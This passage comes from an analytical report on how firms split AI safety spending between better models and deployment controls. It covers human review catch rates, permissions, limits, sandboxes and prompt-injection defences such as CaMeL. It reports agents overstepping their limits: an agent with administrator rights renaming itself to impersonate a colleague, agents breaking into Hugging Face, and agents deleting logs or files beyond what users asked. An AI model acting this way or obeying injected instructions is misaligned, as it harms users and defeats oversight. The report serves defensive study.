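The 97% figure also covers only organisations that had an incident. If organisations without incidents lacked access controls just as often, the figure would be no evidence that these controls prevent incidents.

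Weak controls do not prove that a company spends too much on its model. Many of these organisations probably rent a model from a developer and spend nothing on training. Removing an unneeded privilege may also cost very little, so the 74% could reflect haste more than a shortage of money. Still, if so many organisations have skipped basic restrictions, they have good reason to spend their next dollar on controls.

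### Sales and friction

A better model makes fewer mistakes and also attracts customers, while a control mainly reduces harm and can make the product slower or more annoying to use. For example, a customer who has to wait a day for someone to approve a refund may prefer a shop that pays immediately.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. For example, a safety measure might reduce usefulness as much as slowing all of the developer's work by 20% would. Competition makes such a loss harder to accept. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders think the race for AI supremacy may be incompatible with safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life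 Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. But competition could reduce every kind of safety spending, so these reports are weak evidence that it reduces spending on controls more than on alignment research.

Controls can also make a product easier to sell, because a cautious customer will not give an agent access to payments or medical records without them. Choi models this effect with a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Its profit is the value of the AI minus security spending and the expected loss from breaches. Choi assumes that companies with immature controls give more capable AI wider access, so a breach does more damage when the AI is more capable.

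If the company chooses its security spending to maximise profit, the best scope of deployment in Choi's model works out as:

**best scope = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)**

Here θ is the capability of the AI and μ is how ready the organisation is to use it. λ measures how large the loss from a breach is for a given scope and capability, and good access controls and containment reduce it. The formula applies when λθ is at least 1 and the result is positive. With μ set to 4 for illustration, it gives these results:

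| Containment | Best scope when θ = 1 | Best scope when θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (λ = 4) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Strong (λ = 1) | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Given a model twice as capable, the company deploys it less if containment is weak and slightly more widely if containment is strong. The company therefore has a commercial reason to pay for containment, since it cannot otherwise make full use of the better model. Choi does not claim that capable AI always gets wider access, and a company that already restricts each system to what it needs would not face this problem.

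### Who bears the loss

A company has less reason to prevent a loss that falls on someone else. In the same model, suppose λ is really 4 but the company pays only a quarter of any loss. It will act as if λ were 1. When θ is 1, it will deploy the AI twice as widely as would be best if everyone's losses counted, and spend nothing on security.

However, losses that fall on outsiders also weaken the company's incentive to improve the model. If the company pays only a quarter of every loss, lowering p or q is worth only a quarter as much to it. On its own, this would reduce the company's safety budget without changing the best way to divide it.

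The division of spending changes if a better model also brings in revenue. Suppose the next dollar prevents $4 of losses and earns $1 in extra profit if spent on the model, or prevents $8 of losses if spent on controls. A company that bears all the losses gains $5 from the model and $8 from the controls, so it should buy the controls. If it bears only a fifth of the losses, it gains $1.80 from the model and $1.60 from the controls, so it will choose the model. It will prefer the model whenever it bears less than a quarter of the losses.

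This combination is probably the best reason to expect a systematic bias towards models. The bias should be strongest where the harm falls on users or bystanders. Strauss and colleagues mention lawsuits against Character.ai over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. In such cases, the company pays only if a court or public pressure forces it to.

The bias should be much weaker when a mistake costs the deployer its own money, as a wrong refund does. Courts can also make the deployer pay for other people's losses. Air Canada, for example, had to compensate a customer after its chatbot invented a policy. Data breaches are expensive too, and Choi cites an IBM estimate that the average breach in 2024 cost $4.88 million.

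Developers bear some losses as well. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that companies may face civil and criminal liability for rogue agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026).

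A company's legal form could also make it give more weight to outsiders' losses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects. It is unclear how much this duty changes its spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the company's filing plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety, and that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

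### Separate developers and deployers

Srivastava and Sah observe that one team commonly develops a model and another deploys it, often at a different company. The developer may then know little about what happens after a failure, and the deployer cannot retrain the model.

Strauss and colleagues write that a developer's own chat product may have filters and other safeguards that are missing when another business connects to the same model through an API (a programming interface). That business is then responsible for adding them. They found little or no published research on how many businesses add such safeguards or how well the safeguards work. They also point out that Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study conversations while protecting privacy, covered users of its app but not its business customers.

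A deployer that wrongly assumes the developer has taken care of safety will spend too little on controls. But the separation between developer and deployer can also lead to too little spending on the model. A shop that bears the cost of wrong refunds has a good reason to buy controls, since it cannot fix the model. The developer does not bear that cost, so it has little reason to reduce those errors unless customers will pay for a more accurate model.

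### What firms can measure

Published scores mostly measure models. Silva found that 94% of safety papers use automated metrics, which can usually be run without customers or staff. A developer can advertise a high score, and a buyer can compare it with a rival's. An approval step is harder to score because its value depends on who does the approving and how busy they are. Managers who rely on published scores may therefore spend money on models, where they can see scores improve.

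Model tests also have limits. Strauss and colleagues note that benchmarks cover failures that researchers already know about, and that a new model has probably seen many of the questions in training. Some controls are much easier to check. For example, an inspector can send a refund request above the limit and see whether the server rejects it. Redwood Research similarly argues that outsiders can evaluate AI control more reliably than alignment. AI control means safeguards that should work even if the model is trying to get around them. Buyers and inspectors who ask for tests of controls could give companies a reason to invest in them.

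Prevented harm is also hard to see. If nothing goes wrong for a year, a finance director may wonder whether the company needed its monitoring team. Tom's Hardware reports that David Robinson, a former safety transparency lead at OpenAI, says the company fixes problems only when they emerge. He also says that OpenAI and other developers work with far less redundancy than the nuclear and aviation industries. This is one former employee's view. Redundancy largely means having extra safeguards in case one fails, so his criticism is partly about controls.

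The invisibility of prevented mistakes does not clearly favour spending on the model, though. When a server rejects a request, it can record the attempt, so the shop can later count how many bad refunds its spending limit stopped. There is no such record when a better model never attempts the wrong refund. A company that keeps good logs may therefore find it easier to justify a spending limit than the extra cost of a better model.

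Serious incidents also make the value of prevention obvious for a while. Tom's Hardware links Robinson's criticism to the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. So at least one developer has accepted a commercial cost to improve its security.

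### Law and insurance

The European Union's AI Act will require controls on systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding a decision or stopping the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The rules would cover a bank that uses AI to assess individuals for credit, but probably not a shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds.

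These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act can therefore have influenced current spending only where companies are preparing early. Article 15 also requires accuracy and robustness, so companies will have to spend on the model as well.

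A legal requirement can increase spending on controls without directing it to the best ones. Redwood Research points out that lawmakers have to choose measures in advance and partly based on what outsiders can verify. A regulated company will look for the cheapest way to satisfy the regulator, which may not be the cheapest way to reduce harm. For example, a bank might hire reviewers who meet the formal requirements but give them too little time to read the applications.

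Tom's Hardware reports that in the United States, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) have made a voluntary promise to "self-police" their AI development. Insurers could be stricter by refusing to cover companies that lack certain controls, as cyber insurers often do when an applicant doesn't use multi-factor authentication. It is unclear how many insurers now set such conditions for AI agents.

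### Could outside money displace company money?

If companies already have good commercial reasons to fund safety, charities and governments that fund the same work may add little. A profit-seeking developer should keep paying for safety until the next dollar spent on it earns no more than a dollar spent on making the model more capable. Suppose a developer would spend $10 million on monitoring, and a foundation pays for $3 million of the same work. The developer can then cut its own monitoring budget to $7 million and spend the $3 million it saves on building more capable models, which leaves total spending on monitoring at $10 million.

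Outside work fully displaces a developer's own spending only if it closely substitutes for something the developer would have bought anyway. A control that stops wrong refunds probably meets this condition, because businesses will pay for it. A control against a rare disaster that would mostly harm outsiders has much less commercial value. If the developer would have spent nothing on it, the foundation's $3 million raises total spending by the full $3 million.

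The argument also assumes that companies know what safety work is worth to them and spend accordingly. If Robinson is right that OpenAI waits for problems to emerge, it may be spending less than its commercial interest justifies. Outside researchers could then do useful work years before the company saw a reason to.

Research can also make a control cheaper or less disruptive. Redwood Research distinguishes persuading a developer to give up more usefulness for safety from finding techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness. If outside researchers halve the cost of monitoring an agent, a developer might spend less on monitoring and still get more of it. Some companies that had no monitoring might also start buying it.

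Even if companies fund safety up to its commercial value, they may spend too little. A company that bears a fifth of the losses will stop spending when the next dollar saves it a dollar, even though that dollar would prevent $5 of harm in total.

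## How many AI failures do human reviewers stop?

Human review is one of the most common deployment controls. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% of 86 deployed systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In their bank example, Srivastava and Sah assume that reviewers catch 85% of failures. In recent experiments, people who had to approve an agent's actions stopped between 14% and 76% of the bad ones.

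### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Expected loss depends on the share of failures that a reviewer lets through. If the reviewer sees every failure, and every failure would otherwise do harm, q equals this share. If some failures would have been harmless anyway, q equals this share multiplied by the value q would have without review.

Overall accuracy is the share of decisions a reviewer gets right, counting both bad requests stopped and good requests approved. In ordinary use, good requests far outnumber bad ones. If 3 requests in 100 are bad, a reviewer who approves everything is right 97% of the time but stops none of the bad requests.

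In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from an AI agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt were right 68% of the time but approved 55% of the bad requests. If only 3% of the requests had been bad and the volunteers had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 90% of the time while still approving 55% of the bad requests.

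Accuracy can also rise without any gain in safety. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology firm judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. A new interface, which listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, raised their accuracy from 73% to 77%. But the detailed results imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole improvement came from no longer rejecting correct answers. With the new interface, participants were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the old one. The study is small, so these figures are rough.

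### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

The largest of these experiments involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which in its manual mode asks the user for permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

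Human reviewers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). A classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block each command, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

Adding the human reviewers to the classifier would have helped very little. The classifier allowed 116 commands, and the reviewers stopped only 6 of them (about 5%). If the two had made their mistakes independently, the reviewers would have stopped about 16. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore overstate the protection from using both.

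The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. However, Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous command would appear. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, they could make up a larger share of the testers late in a session, which could account for some of the decline.

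Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making the classifier the default. The study gives no false-alarm rate for this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is somewhat reassuring about false alarms. In that post's tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' work, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

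The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and someone who could lose a live database might read more carefully. The earlier post acknowledges that a person who already checks every action carefully would arguably be worse off with the classifier. After the larger study, Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Real use also provides some evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. A model graded the sessions. Users chose which mode to work in, so other differences between the users or their tasks could explain the gap.

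### User studies with higher catch rates

Reviewers have done much better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

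Some of the overreach was fairly mild. In that group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 35% let it read private messages. A traveller might welcome the call, so the share of overreach that people approved probably overstates the harm.

Hossain and colleagues' results show how much the information in a request can matter. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send it to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. A reviewer who sees only this request cannot tell that it breaks the user's instruction.

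Hossain and colleagues gave different groups progressively more help:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
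| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. The final version also stated plainly what would happen, such as that the attachment contained raw invoice rows. This may have helped further, but after adjustment the results are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. It made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests whether they saw the log or the summary.

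These catch rates are probably too high for everyday work, because half of the requests in the study were bad. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output, notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Anthropic's testers each faced a single dangerous command among many ordinary prompts, which is closer to normal use. Some of the gap between the studies could be due to how common bad requests were, and some to differences in the participants and tasks.

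### The bank's return on review, recalculated

The catch rates can replace the assumed rate in the credit-underwriting example, where a fully automated bank loses $1,275,000 a month and review costs $100,000. The table below applies each catch rate to the failures that would otherwise have caused harm, so a rate of 13.6% lowers q from the 0.85 that Srivastava and Sah assume without review to about 0.73. They set q with review to one minus the catch rate, which would not work here because a rate of 13.6% would raise q to 0.864.

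| Source of the catch rate | Harmful failures stopped | Monthly saving | Saving after the cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and Sah, assumed | 82% | $1,050,000 | $950,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence summary | 75.8% | $967,000 | $867,000 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | $760,000 | $660,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% | $574,000 | $474,000 |
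| Anthropic, early in a session | 17% | $217,000 | $117,000 |
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | $173,400 | $73,400 |
| Break-even | 7.8% | $100,000 | $0 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $64,000 | −$36,000 |

If its reviewers performed like Anthropic's testers, the bank would gain $73,400 a month from review instead of $950,000. Review would lose money if the reviewers performed as the testers did after 50 prompts.

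These transfers are only illustrative, because a tester who clicks through permission prompts does a very different job from a loan officer who reads an application. The bank's budget works out to at least $100 for each application that staff review, which pays for far more than 16 seconds of their time. But a bad credit decision may look sensible, unlike the clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic planted.

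The table also suggests that better review can be worth paying for. Switching from the short description to the consequence summary would save the bank another $393,000 a month. It would also double the time per decision, so review would cost about $200,000 a month instead of $100,000 if costs rose in proportion. The extra spending would be worthwhile if the improvement carried over to loans and rejecting a few more good applications cost the bank less than about $290,000 a month.

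### Why reviewers miss errors

Besides approval fatigue, reviewers can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, even on the first request they see.

In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The agent often failed to find the price for a child and estimated it instead. This happened in six attempts, and only three of those participants noticed. None of the three worked out the right answer. In another of their studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the process may have made this worse. Participants recognised only 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, compared with 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed.

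Experienced people take shortcuts too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly worked with programming agents. Twelve of them worked for Microsoft, as the interviewers did, so the group may not be typical. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is a sensible way to save time but misses any error the tests don't cover. The overconfident participants in *Looks Fine to Me* seem to have had a similar habit. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the specific change.

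Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) revives Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. This position paper draws on research into several kinds of automation, so it is better evidence that the risk exists than of how quickly bank staff, for example, would lose their judgement.

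In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings presented as coming from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Some of the scans with wrong suggestions may have been hard to rate anyway, so automation bias may not explain the whole drop. Still, the results suggest that expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

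### When more review makes a system less safe

If reviewing requests uses up a person's attention, each unnecessary request leaves less for the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with a simulated reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly. With each further request, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%.

The simulation uses 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which are dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An automatic guard scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. If the guard sends every action, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If it sends only the riskiest 64% and lets the rest run without review, the share falls to 42%. The actions that skip review are less likely to be dangerous, and the reviewer can give the others more attention.

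Results for other reviewers follow the same pattern:

| Requests the reviewer can judge before tiring | Best share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. If reviewers never tired, reviewing everything would be best. The drop in catch rate from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study supports the general idea, but showing reviewers like those testers fewer prompts might only keep the rate near 17%, which would still let through 83% of dangerous commands. Reducing prompts therefore can't be enough without other changes.

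In Yan's study, one group had a model approve routine actions, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10. Participants in this group still saw all 7 overreach actions and approved 46% of them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Perhaps fewer prompts didn't help because 18 in a couple of minutes are too few to tire anyone.

A third group set their own rules in advance, choosing whether to allow, forbid or have the agent ask about spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. These rules also cut prompts to about 11, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the agent asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. Yan added some participants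 to this group without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

The best evidence for directing human attention to risky cases comes from a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening that randomly assigned more than 80,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI system scored each scan's risk, and generally two radiologists read the highest-risk scans while one read the rest. In early results (Lång and colleagues, 2023), the AI-supported procedure required 44% fewer readings, and radiologists using it found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the standard procedure.

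The trial supports using a risk score to allocate attention, but the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, which may explain some of the improvement. A human still read every scan, so the result doesn't show that low-risk cases can go without review. It also doesn't give a value for q, because it counts the cancers radiologists found, not the AI errors they corrected.

### How much review does a reliable system need?

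A deployer can also ask how many cases people must review to reach a given level of reliability. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates this for AI agents in businesses. In one of its results, reported in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy without human help, but one needed people to review 39.2% of cases to reach 76% reliability, while the other needed 29.6%. The second may have been better at signalling which cases were doubtful. A deployer that chose between them on accuracy alone could pay for a third more review than necessary.

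However, these figures depend on the assumed success rate of reviewers. When *READY or Not* lowers that rate from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that people must review rises by 23 percentage points, to 76%, and no system that handles any cases by itself exceeds 77.5% reliability.

How much human review is needed depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose an agent gets 60% of cases right and people review a random selection of them. To reach 76% accuracy overall, reviewers who are right 90% of the time must check 53% of cases, and reviewers who are right 80% of the time must check 80% of cases. If reviewers are right 75% of the time, no amount of review is enough. An organisation that has never measured its reviewers' accuracy can't know which of these situations it is in.

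### What makes review work

Time and information seem to help most when the deployer provides them together. The reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study needed about twice as long to read the fuller evidence, so an employer that provided the evidence without the extra time would probably lose much of the benefit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a reviewer who skims a code change as weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. It cites research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A bank could put the evidence for an applicant's income beside the agent's recommendation so the loan officer doesn't have to search for it.

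Reviewers also need the power to stop the action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of the ways people and agents fail together, separates errors that nobody notices from cases in which someone notices but cannot regain control. Summer Yue's case belongs to the second group, since she saw what her agent was doing with her emails but couldn't stop it from her phone. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval, rather than just accept or reject its suggestion. That option could make it easier to object to an action that is nearly right.

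Approval requests should be few and should concern decisions that people can judge. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't show whether they read them, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were bad. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. They may reject many of these for reasons of taste rather than safety, but they clearly read them. Approving a plan still can't replace checks on individual actions, because an agent may depart from its plan.

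Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotating reviewers before they tire, and teaching them to recognise fatigue. Pay might also matter, since Bastani and Cachon, cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, show that as an AI system becomes more accurate, an employer has to pay its supervisors more to keep them vigilant. These ideas are reasonable, but a deployer would still need to find out whether they work for its own staff.

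A deployer can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become reflexive long before any failure reveals it, so a year without a known failure is poor evidence that reviewers are paying attention. A deployer can, as Anthropic did, insert a known bad request into ordinary work, make sure that approving it has no effect, and record what the reviewer does. It should also count how many good requests reviewers reject, since a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every planted error.

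The test has to be fairly large. If the bank plants 30 bad applications and its reviewers catch 4, the catch rate is 13%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 30%, so the bank would not know whether its reviewers exceed the 7.8% they need to pay for themselves. If they caught 40 out of 300, the plausible range would be about 10% to 18%, and the bank could be reasonably confident that review was worth the money. The bank would also have to spread out the planted cases. About 30 real failures occur each month in the example, so adding 300 at once would make errors much more common and might make the reviewers more alert than usual.

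## What do limits and automatic checks prevent?

A spending limit on a payment server applies the same way to every request, while human reviewers tire. The server rejects a payment over the limit before any money moves, so nobody has to notice a problem first. Other automatic controls, such as monitoring and rollback, let the agent act first and depend on a fast response. Blocking an action in advance is more dependable, but it only covers actions that the deployer thought to forbid. Most of these controls also make the agent less useful.

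### Permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a case where this would have helped. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. With an ordinary user account, it probably couldn't have changed its name, though it could still have messaged the wrong person.

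Least privilege is also central to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file on the company's computers. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when the system starts, since an agent may then keep using access it should have lost.

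Permissions can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of programming agents mishandling files. The reports cover 158 confirmed harms, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated damage. Of the harms and attacks, 42% affected something outside the project the agent was working on. Confining each agent to its project folder would have done little to prevent the other 58%. It would also have blocked some legitimate work, because programs often need settings and tools stored elsewhere.

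People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a session in which nothing went wrong, so the study can't show how often agents damage files. It is better evidence about the kinds of damage agents cause and the weaknesses of existing safeguards.

### Limits on amounts and rates

Suppose a shop's agent would make 100 wrong refunds in a month, 90 of $50 and 10 of $1,000, for a total loss of $14,500. If the payment server rejects every refund above $200, the loss falls to $4,500. The limit reduces q, the probability that a failure leads to harm, by only 10%, but it reduces expected loss by 69% because it blocks the largest refunds.

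Staff now have to handle legitimate refunds above $200. If there are 200 of these a month and each takes ten minutes, the limit adds about 33 hours of work, which costs $1,000 at $30 an hour. That is worth paying to save $10,000, provided that staff refuse the ten wrong refunds if those customers ask again.

The limit doesn't stop the 90 small refunds, so the shop also needs a cap on the daily total or on the number of refunds per hour. But once the agent reaches the cap, customers with valid claims have to wait too.

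### Isolation and staged release

An isolated agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach. This can limit the damage from mistakes that nobody foresaw, but useful work often requires outside access. Poorly fitting sandboxes contributed to 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. Some blocked ordinary jobs such as running tests, after which the software offered to rerun the command without the sandbox. Repeated offers lead users to turn the protection off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, and isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

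Staged release limits how many people a failure can reach. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes the six agencies' advice to deploy agents incrementally, starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. In Srivastava's invented example, the refund agent first handles 5% of customer requests for 30 days. This limit reduces the total loss during the pilot, but each request the agent handles is as risky as before. Srivastava therefore doesn't accept a small pilot as a substitute for a control that blocks the harm.

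A pilot can also reveal common problems before they reach everyone, but it will probably miss rare ones. If the shop receives 20,000 requests a month, the pilot covers 1,000. A failure that happens once in 10,000 requests has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the pilot. After full release, the shop should expect two such failures a month. The shop also goes without most of the agent's benefits while the pilot runs.

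### Text that the agent cannot trust

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an agent may read. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model can't separate them because it processes everything as text to be continued. David C thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection.

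He therefore recommends making attacks less likely and limiting the damage they can do, mainly through fixed rules outside the model. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may not have a good use for a language model. The six agencies take a similar view of agents in general, recommending "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Their advice supports spending on deployment controls, but it is based on security judgement, not a comparison of what each dollar buys.

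One simple rule that David C cites is to give an agent no more access than the person whose text it is reading. An agent that reads emails from strangers would have almost no access. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses two models. The first receives the user's request but not the untrusted text, and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will use and in what order. The second can summarise the untrusted text or extract facts from it, but has no tools. Instructions planted in that text may distort the summary, but they can't add a new step, such as a payment, to the program. CaMeL can also enforce rules about where data may go, such as a ban on emailing private records to outsiders.

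*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) reports that an agent defended by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in *AgentDojo*, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *AgentDojo* (2024) is a standard test with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. An organisation that adopted CaMeL would therefore lose about one in twelve of the tasks its agent could otherwise complete.

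*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on groups of agents that delegate work to each other. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it separately. But the researchers showed that protecting each agent separately doesn't guarantee the group's safety. They built a version that tracks untrusted text as it passes between agents, and no attack in their test succeeded against it. The loss of usefulness tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest ones.

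Automatic screening tries to recognise malicious text before the agent acts on it, but it can sharply reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 60.9% of AgentDojo tasks with attacks present when it had no defence, and 32.0% with a detector. Some of this drop may come from the test itself, because in some tasks the planted text replaces information that the agent needs. Repeating the user's request raised completion to 69.9%, but this relies on the model to follow the right instruction, so it offers no guarantee.

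Screening can also check the agent's actions instead of the text it reads, as the Claude Code classifier does when it blocks dangerous commands. Both kinds of screening rely on judgement and will sometimes be wrong, whereas enforcing a refund limit only requires comparing two numbers.

### Undoing the damage

A deployer has less need to prevent actions that it can easily reverse. Among the file reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 31% of cases were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort to reverse, and 40% involved some permanent loss.

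The proposed remedy is YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, it shows the agent which files changed and lets the agent return to an earlier state. It also asks the user for permission before the agent opens certain sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 routine-looking tasks with hidden side effects, such as a code checker that deletes files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the harmful changes as normal, but YoloFS still held them back so that the user could reject them.

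Those three cases again depend on a person's attention. A list of deleted files is easier to judge than an obscure command, but the study didn't test whether users would read it. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easier to spot than in a large program.

Claude Code completed 99% of 112 simple file tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of approval requests per task was 0.4 with YoloFS, down from 0.9. A control that replaces many small interruptions with one final review can apparently save users time as well as protect their files.

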